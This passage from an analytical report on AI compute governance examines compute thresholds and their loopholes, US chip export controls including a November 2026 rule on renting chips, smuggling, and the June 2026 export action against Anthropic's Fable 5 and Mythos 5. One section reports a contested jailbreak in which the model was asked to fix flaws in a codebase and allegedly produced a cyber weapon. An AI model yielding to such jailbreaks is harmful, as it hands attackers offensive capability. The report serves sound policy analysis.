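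A rating of "high" does not measure whether a government will admit inspectors. The technology to inspect a military data centre exists, but such a site may be the one a country is least willing to show a rival's inspectors. The scheme also needs a lot of inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with the help of more than 1,400 cameras, and a limit of 16 chips could easily cover more sites than the agency monitors unless governments merged the small ones.

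### How a threshold loses its effect

**Better algorithms** weaken a compute threshold fastest if the higher of the estimates Barnett collected is right. The estimates are that the compute needed for the same result falls threefold or sixtyfold a year. After three years, training that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 4×10^24, at the low estimate and 10^26 / 60^3, or about 5×10^20, at the high one. The first figure is still above the proposed cap, and 16 H100s would need more than seven years to reach it, compared with about eight hours for the second.

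Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would also have to lower the permitted cluster size. Even at the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of one H100 after three years to give the same protection. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, a measure they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

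It will be hard to tell how well such restrictions work if AI systems do more of the research. The draft assumes that a small number of human experts drive progress and that officials can keep track of them. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance the field much on their own. Developers have since released much stronger models, and Barnett warns that tracking people would be far less effective once models can do the work.

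**Training spread over many sites** already works for smaller models. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on several continents, connected by ordinary internet lines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND analysis that BLOOM's training, at 5.8×10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been split into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP each. Eight clusters of 16 H100s working together could pass the proposed agreement's cap in about three months. This would be a breach, because the draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but an inspector would have to discover that the sites were connected. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent operator might evade the providers' checks. It is unclear whether distributed training can produce models as good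 as those from a single large site.

**Further training of an existing model** usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original computation. If the company can't know the original computation and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many firms that make small adaptations. Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For a model the size of GPT-4, this is about 0.5% of the original computation, which is 70 times stricter than the European threshold. This limit would still permit some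 changes that remove a model's safeguards.

A company could also train a model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this loophole.

**More computation at inference** can make up for less during training, for example when a model tries many answers and picks the best. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that does much more computation per answer. None of the threshold rules Ansari compared accounts for this. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says that greater use of inference threatens the whole threshold approach, because a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model.

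The same paper points out, however, that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to use most of it well without substantial further research. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Inference is therefore a more serious problem for the European law, which has no such inspectors, than for the proposed agreement.

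### Is computation the right thing to count?

Hooker argues that thresholds like these are likely to fail even if every developer reports honestly, because training computation is a poor guide to risk. Small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Cleaner data and better training methods account for much of the difference. Researchers have also often failed to predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and neither the American nor the European rule includes a justification for its number. Models far below both thresholds already cause harm, for example by producing toxic text or revealing memorised private data.

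Hooker also thinks the rules leave too much undefined. If they don't specify which operations count, developers can choose the counting method that keeps them under the threshold. She proposes instead a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines computation with other measures of risk.

Her comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they look. They count weights rather than training computation, and a small model may use more computation than its size suggests because it trains on much more text. They also tend to compare a newer model with an older one. This shows that methods improved, but among models of the same date, those trained with the most computation may still be the most capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made that argument when GPT-4 was a leading model, saying that the most advanced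 language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that computation is a rough measure and want to use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them "one tool among many" and says that capability tests should supplement them. Computation is practical because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Hooker's percentage would be less convenient because a developer can't know how its model will rank among those that competitors release later in the year. A regulator could use the previous year's figures instead.

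Even a first filter must exclude most models to be useful. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A small AI Office could hardly examine 165 models closely. One proposal is to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would roughly halve the number of models covered.

But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. The European rule is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so it makes sense to raise its threshold as leading developers use more computation. A rule meant to prevent one particular dangerous ability should have its threshold lowered over time, because that ability takes less computation every year. The two purposes will therefore eventually need separate thresholds.

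Hooker's criticism is a stronger objection to a ban than to a set of duties. In Europe, a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold can say so and be released from the extra duties, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The proposed agreement exempts safe uses such as medical technology, and its technical body could adjust the cap at short notice. But developers would not be allowed to train a general-purpose model over the cap, so nobody would learn whether it would have been dangerous.

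### Objections to a halt, and the answers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful abilities, burden industry and financial markets, surrender the American lead in AI and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt despite these drawbacks. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The worry is therefore common among researchers, but most respondents put the chance lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could accept every other step in the argument and still reject the halt.

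Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world because rivals that did not comply could catch up. They estimate that a Chinese company would do so in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if only those two countries paused. The agreement would offer chips to countries that join and sanction those that stay out. But the draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that decided to leave could start a prohibited training run fairly quickly. Destroying the chips and the chip factories would lengthen the warning time before such a run to perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips for their benefits, and trust that monitoring and the threat of enforcement would be enough.

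Such an agreement would also concentrate power. Two governments could veto large training runs anywhere, and officials would keep lists of researchers and their employers. Sastry and colleagues had already warned about centralising control over computing power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that chips with remote off-switches would give the countries that make them leverage over those that import them. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence first could gain unrivalled power, perhaps held by ten people or fewer. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without a halt. If it isn't, the surveillance would do real harm for little benefit.

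Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as some critics would prefer. They say a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards governments would have to control every cluster capable of running it. They add that delay would let more chips spread to more places. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to any of this, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Barnett argues that some of the groundwork is worth doing even for governments that never want a halt, because they would need much the same chip tracking and monitoring to slow AI development or to require particular safety techniques.

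## Do chip export controls hold when chips can be smuggled or rented?

No government caps the size of training runs, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit what Chinese companies can train by controlling the chips they would need. Until November 2026, a breach meant that a chip had gone to a prohibited country or company. Since then, a breach can also occur when a prohibited company rents a chip, even if the chip was bought lawfully and never leaves the buyer's data centre.

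### How the rules pick out a chip and its buyer

American exporters have to check how powerful a chip is, where it is going and who owns the company that will receive it.

BIS, the US export-control agency, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion individual operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same.

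Before the latest rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any destination if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A German carmaker could therefore import H100s into Germany without a licence, but a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary could not.

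BIS has changed these tests several times. The October 2022 rules considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could get a powerful processor under the limit by slowing its connections. A year later, BIS replaced that test with one for performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The same revision, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), introduced the headquarters test and required exporters to notify BIS before selling certain chips just below the limits. It took effect that November.

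### Country caps that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its final days in January 2025, would have limited quantity as well. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could have bought unlimited chips, unless their parent company came from an embargoed country. Officials would have refused licences by default for China and the other embargoed countries. Every other country would have received a standard allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which its government could have as much as doubled by making security commitments to the United States.

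The US AI diffusion rule allowed a single buyer to receive chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A large cloud company could get one authorisation to build data centres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

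Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that Iceland, Israel and much of eastern Europe fell outside the favoured group. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters began asking whether it had also stopped enforcing the part of the headquarters test that the rule had moved to a different section of the regulations. BIS answered a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that it hadn't. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to acquire advanced processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without the required licences. BIS didn't order anyone to switch such chips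 off, and it let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing them until further notice.

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some chips, moving to case-by-case review of H200 sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, among other things, testing by an independent party in the United States and proof that the sales won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. In July, BIS approved the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence, according to its *News and Updates*.

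### Why renting was lawful, or seemed to be

As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Smuggling may explain part of this, but much of the demand came from data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

BIS long treated such rentals as outside its rules. In 2009 it advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network wasn't exporting anything, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results. In October 2023 BIS wrote that it was "concerned" that China might use rented computing to undermine the chip controls, and was still considering how to respond. The Diffusion Rule would have closed this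 gap indirectly, by presuming that certain rentals for training would end in the unlicensed export of a controlled model, but BIS left it open by deciding not to enforce the rule.

The November 2026 rule addresses renting directly. BIS (2026) announced it as a measure on remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology" (the agency now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

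According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS wants to keep large amounts of computing power from companies that might help to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset the military balance. Whether the rule applies depends on how much computing power a company gets and where it has its headquarters, and no evidence of any such use is required.

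### What the November rule requires

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries access to chips with a combined rating of more than 12 million TPP. Officials judge applications case by case.

**Linked data centres** count as one. Sites are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. A company can't stay below the threshold just by splitting its chips between two buildings.

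The rule also covers **indirect access**, in which a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

**Presumed knowledge** makes it risky for a seller not to ask. Under American export law, knowledge already includes awareness that something is highly probable. A chip seller must now find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

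The controls also cover **later changes of use** for chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that bought chips for local customers would need permission to rent them to a Chinese company two years later, and that the exporter must warn it of this when it sells the chips. Operators that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

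The exception for **commercial recommender systems** covers data centres that provide restricted companies with computing power only for ranking, filtering or suggesting products, services or content. It excludes systems that generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, but BIS must rely largely on the operator's account of how the chips are used.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Chips for a Brazilian hospital network would need a licence even if the network had no Chinese customers. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS can add more countries.

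The rule also tightens restrictions on advanced chips that foreign factories make for outside designers, to stop Chinese companies from replacing American chips with their own designs made abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, who aren't the target but can't qualify for one of the two kinds of trusted status and may not yet have the other.

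The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never left the country. American officials can inspect those sites and demand their records much more easily than they could in Malaysia. Still, it is odd that a Chinese company may face a licence requirement if it rents a cluster in Johor but not if it rents an identical one in Texas.

### How much computing the threshold allows

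National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. At 2025 prices, 758 H100s would cost about $24 million.

Such a cluster would take just over a year to train a large model using 10^25 FLOP. On 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5×10^17. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that speed, or 3×10^17 operations a second. The run would then take 10^25 / (3×10^17), or about 33 million seconds. The second column of figures assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, which gives nearly the same speed per H100 as Scher and colleagues assumed for their proposed agreement.

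| Size of the training run | 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak | 8-bit numbers, 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the cap Scher and colleagues propose | 39 days | 15 days |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold | 386 days | 154 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 10.6 years | 4.2 years |

These times are roughly the same for any mixture of chips, because the threshold is set in TPP. They would be longer for a chip whose rating is based on 4-bit numbers but which is used for training with 16-bit ones.

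The threshold therefore seems low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model in one rented data centre without a licence. It would do much less to stop smaller training runs or the further training of an existing model. It also leaves room for inference, since a site with 94 eight-chip H200 servers, each running its own copy of a large model, stays just under the limit.

BIS applies the threshold to each site or linked group of sites, so it doesn't cap how much a company can rent in total. Training one model at several sites requires constant exchanges of data, which would probably make the sites count as linked. Answering users' questions doesn't require these exchanges, since each copy of a model can work alone. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than use.

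### Can BIS regulate a rental?

Congress gave BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, as BIS used to say, and services are not on that list. The rule avoids this limit by treating a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner.

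The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority to regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill hasn't become law. BIS had supported it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, so WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the agency can lawfully impose everything in its new rule.

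BIS also now says that its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, always covered chips whose exclusive or primary remote user was such a company. A primary user is one with more than 50% of the computing power. BIS urges companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", which seems an understatement. In the same month that BIS published the 2023 rule, it described renting as a problem and said it was still considering a regulatory response, so a company that read this as permission would have a good argument in court.

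The requirement for new shipments looks legally safer because it applies to an ordinary export of a physical object and depends on the object's intended use, a kind of test export law has long included. If a court rejected only BIS's power over operators, the agency could still refuse licences for new deliveries. That would give operators that wanted newer American chips a strong reason to cooperate, but BIS would find it much harder to influence an operator content with the chips it has.

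### What officials find out about smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because smugglers don't report their sales. If the November rule ended all rentals abroad and nothing replaced them, China would lose nearly a third of the advanced computing power that the Institute for Progress forecasts it will have at the end of 2027. The share from smuggled chips would rise from 7% to about 10% of what remained. But some customers who could no longer rent chips would presumably try to buy them, which would make smuggling more profitable.

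The industry has become less dismissive of chip smuggling. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special entity list. Such a listing would be an administrative measure, not a finding of guilt, and would not by itself recover chips that had already been diverted.

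The fines BIS has announced give some idea of how enforcement works against large, established companies. Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe an increased focus on enforcement in this period.

| Company and date of penalty | What it exported | Penalty to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools and technology, to Chinese entities tied to military supercomputers | $95 million |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | About $126 million of chipmaking equipment, to a listed Chinese company | About $252 million |
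| Bosch, June 2026 | About $72 million of sensors and car software, to Huawei | About $36 million |

None of these cases involved smuggled AI chips, and enforcement was slow. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and paid its penalty about four years later, by which time an AI chip would have done much of its useful work.

The penalty for Applied Materials was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows. A company that makes a 20% profit on a sale would still profit, on average, if its chance of paying such a fine were below 10%, because 10% of twice the value equals the profit. Large companies have other reasons to obey, such as their reputation and the risk of criminal charges. But a new firm set up to handle one shipment has no reputation to lose, and it may have no money left when the fine arrives.

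Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the countries the chips pass through. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by listing companies. The Vanguard USA also reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Comparing the two figures would be an easy check. If a site had imported 10,000 chips but used only enough power for 5,000, an inspector would have good reason to visit and count them.

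For rented chips, the best evidence is in the operator's customer records. The operator knows who pays and how many chips each customer uses. The seller has to ask for this information, and BIS can then demand the seller's file, so no port searches are needed. But the customer's real owner may be hidden behind other companies, as seemed to be the case with New Matrix, whose building was empty, and an operator that profits from a customer may not investigate it closely.

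A company that rents out chips can cut off a forbidden customer in minutes, whereas officials who trace a smuggled chip to a Chinese data centre have no way to seize it. However, a customer that has already trained a model and downloaded the weights keeps the model after the rental ends.

### Would location checks help?

A chip that could report its location would let sellers and officials notice when it had moved. One software method times the chip's replies to a server, and the chip signs each reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within five milliseconds of sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China.

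A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because the chip may be in Shanghai or in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. Officials would have to treat repeated slow replies, or silence, as a reason to inspect. The method also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require security mechanisms of this sort on exported chips. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), opposes the bill. The association objects to blanket mandates for features it calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and says that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since they would bear the cost and might lose sales. But the worry about trust is plausible, because foreign buyers may wonder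 what else a chip reports if it has to report its location to an American company.

Even a perfect location check would not affect renting. If a chip in Malaysia served a Chinese customer, the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia. Congress would need to require both location checks and customer checks to cover the two main routes, smuggling and renting.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

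The most direct evidence about the November rule concerns Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The rule allows licences, so Moonshot may not lose all access. But the forecast suggests that rented American chips matter a great deal to one of China's leading developers, and that Chinese chips could not quickly replace them.

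H200 server prices tripled in mainland China, which also suggests scarcity, though Beijing's own import limits caused part of it. The growth of rentals in Southeast Asia is better evidence that the controls had some effect, because Chinese companies would have had less reason to rent chips abroad if they could have bought enough at home.

Chinese developers have nevertheless kept releasing competitive models, some of them popular with American customers. Better methods can partly make up for missing chips. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that they cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A Chinese laboratory with one-fifth of an American rival's computing power and access to the same improvements can match the rival's present result once the computation required has fallen to a fifth. That takes about 18 months at the low estimate (ln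 5 / ln 3 years) and a little under five months at the high one (ln 5 / ln 60 years).

The American laboratory will also have advanced by then, so the Chinese one stays behind by about the same interval. Under these assumptions, a control that keeps the ratio of computing power constant also keeps the delay constant. To lengthen the delay from 18 months to three years at the low rate of progress, the United States would have to reduce the Chinese laboratory's share from one-fifth to about one twenty-fifth. These diminishing returns may be one reason people disagree about whether the same controls are working. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to serve users, which falls as methods improve but grows with the number of users.

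Chinese chips are harder to assess. Beijing has a draft plan for data centres to use 80% domestic technology, but China's present reliance on rented Nvidia chips suggests that domestic supply is still short. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS tried to discourage companies from using Huawei's Ascend chips by warning that this risked violating American export rules. The warning may deter a cloud company in Europe that also buys from Nvidia, but is unlikely to deter one in China that can't buy Nvidia's chips.

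### The case for the controls, and against them

The case for the controls can hold even if smuggling is common, provided that getting around the rules costs more, takes longer and yields fewer chips than an ordinary purchase. Chips wear out and become outdated, so an evader has to keep finding new suppliers and risks being caught with each delivery. The companies most affected also need very large numbers of chips. A few thousand smuggled processors can support a university department, but a business that serves hundreds of millions of people can't easily run on them. If AI is improving quickly, even a delay of a few months has value, because it might decide who first uses a new ability for military or intelligence work.

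Renting looked like the largest weakness in this argument until November. If BIS enforces the new rule, Chinese companies will lose the cheapest way around the controls, and the remaining customers will use data centres whose operators must know who they are. Supporters can fairly say that nobody has yet seen how the controls work with the rental gap closed.

Opponents also have a good case, based partly on smuggling and partly on the inconsistency of American policy. The government drew up country caps and dropped them, left exporters unsure about the headquarters test for a year, and now tells data centres that rentals it had appeared to allow were illegal all along. By May 2026 it had also approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. If all were H200s, they would make almost 1,200 clusters of 758 chips, the size that needs a licence when a Chinese company rents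 it abroad. Supporters could answer that officials vetted those buyers and that rented data centres may contain better chips than the H200. It is still hard to see how 758 rented H200s in Malaysia could be a serious danger if several hundred thousand in China are acceptable.

The controls also burden people who have nothing to do with China. Buyers in Brazil and Southeast Asia have to apply for licences, Israeli designers may lose access to factories, and some sellers refuse more customers than the law requires. These burdens give those affected a reason to look for suppliers outside American control, though there may be no good ones at present. If China begins to export competitive chips in quantity, the United States will lose much of its influence over foreign data centres.

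The evidence so far suggests that the controls make large-scale computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies, but don't guarantee that none of them can train a dangerous model. The November rule may help by making rented clusters visible to someone with a legal duty to ask about them. How much it helps will depend on the licences BIS grants by February and on whether operators who don't get one disconnect their customers.

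## Can a model itself be put under export control?

Chip controls affect models indirectly, by limiting the hardware a foreign company can use to train or run them. A government can also try to control a finished model, but it first has to decide what would count as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things a government might control: the weights, access to the running model, and particular outputs.

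Suppose a programmer in Toronto uses a model that an American company runs on a server in Virginia. A control on weights doesn't affect her, because the weights stay in Virginia. A control on access stops her from using the model at all, even for help with a cover letter. A control on outputs lets her use the model but forbids the company to send her certain answers, such as working code for a cyberattack.

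The United States wrote a control on model weights in January 2025 and imposed one on access to models in June 2026. In October 2026, China proposed controls that cover weights but leave access mostly unrestricted.

### A control on weights that BIS never enforced

Besides capping chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the US list of controlled items. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, including any later fine-tuning. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country. BIS would have refused by default for most countries, and for any recipient whose parent company was in China or another embargoed country. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on certain chips under American jurisdiction, so a French developer might have needed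 American permission to send its own model to India.

Published weights were exempt. American export rules generally exclude publicly available information that can be shared without restriction. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the rules exclude it because controlling it would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate.

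The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained open model. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. The effective threshold would therefore have risen with each larger open model, and a Chinese company could have raised it by publishing one. The exemption makes sense if the open model is a good substitute for the closed ones, because withholding them would then achieve little. But training computation is a rough measure of ability, so the exemption could also have freed a newer closed model that was better than the open one.

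BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model met the criteria, and that May it said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't remove the entry, 4E091, until the chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight explain, though many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of it. A control written for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but the department didn't use it. The control would have been of little use against Anthropic's customers, who never receive the weights.

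### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to get a licence before it exported or transferred the Mythos or Fable models to any other country, or to a "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter. In export law, a foreign person is someone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore covered a British engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office, but not a British colleague with a green card.

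Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A rough check would have let some foreign users through, and each could have been a violation even if the user had deceived Anthropic, because civil liability for export violations is strict.

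The shutdown also affected people the government presumably wanted to help. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that it was hampering defensive work (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

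On June 26 the department exempted more than 100 American institutions from the requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but that the letter didn't mention Fable 5. In effect, the department replaced a nationality test that Anthropic couldn't apply with a workable list of names.

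Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic negotiated the commitments privately, and they don't bind its competitors.

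### What the government feared, and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's first letter cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason why the restriction was necessary. The fullest official account came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose position Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. He described the result as a usable cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

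Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic also said that probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop nearly all releases of leading models if it applied to all developers.

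If the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't, switching off Fable 5 achieved little, for the same reason that 4E091 exempted models weaker than a published one. Sacks and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of whether it did, and both are parties to the dispute. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That is easier to explain if officials thought Anthropic's safeguards were unusually weak, or the company unusually uncooperative, than if the ability itself was the danger. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that hostility toward Anthropic played a part. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

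According to Semafor, officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This fits the June 26 letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in the letter, the department said it had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a product will end up with someone other than its approved recipient. Concern about diversion would explain a restriction on Mythos 5 better than one on Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

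Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts, and Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay earlier that month. Anthropic complained that the June letter involved no such process.

### Did Anthropic export anything?

The government would probably have needed to win on each of several legal questions to defend the whole directive in court.

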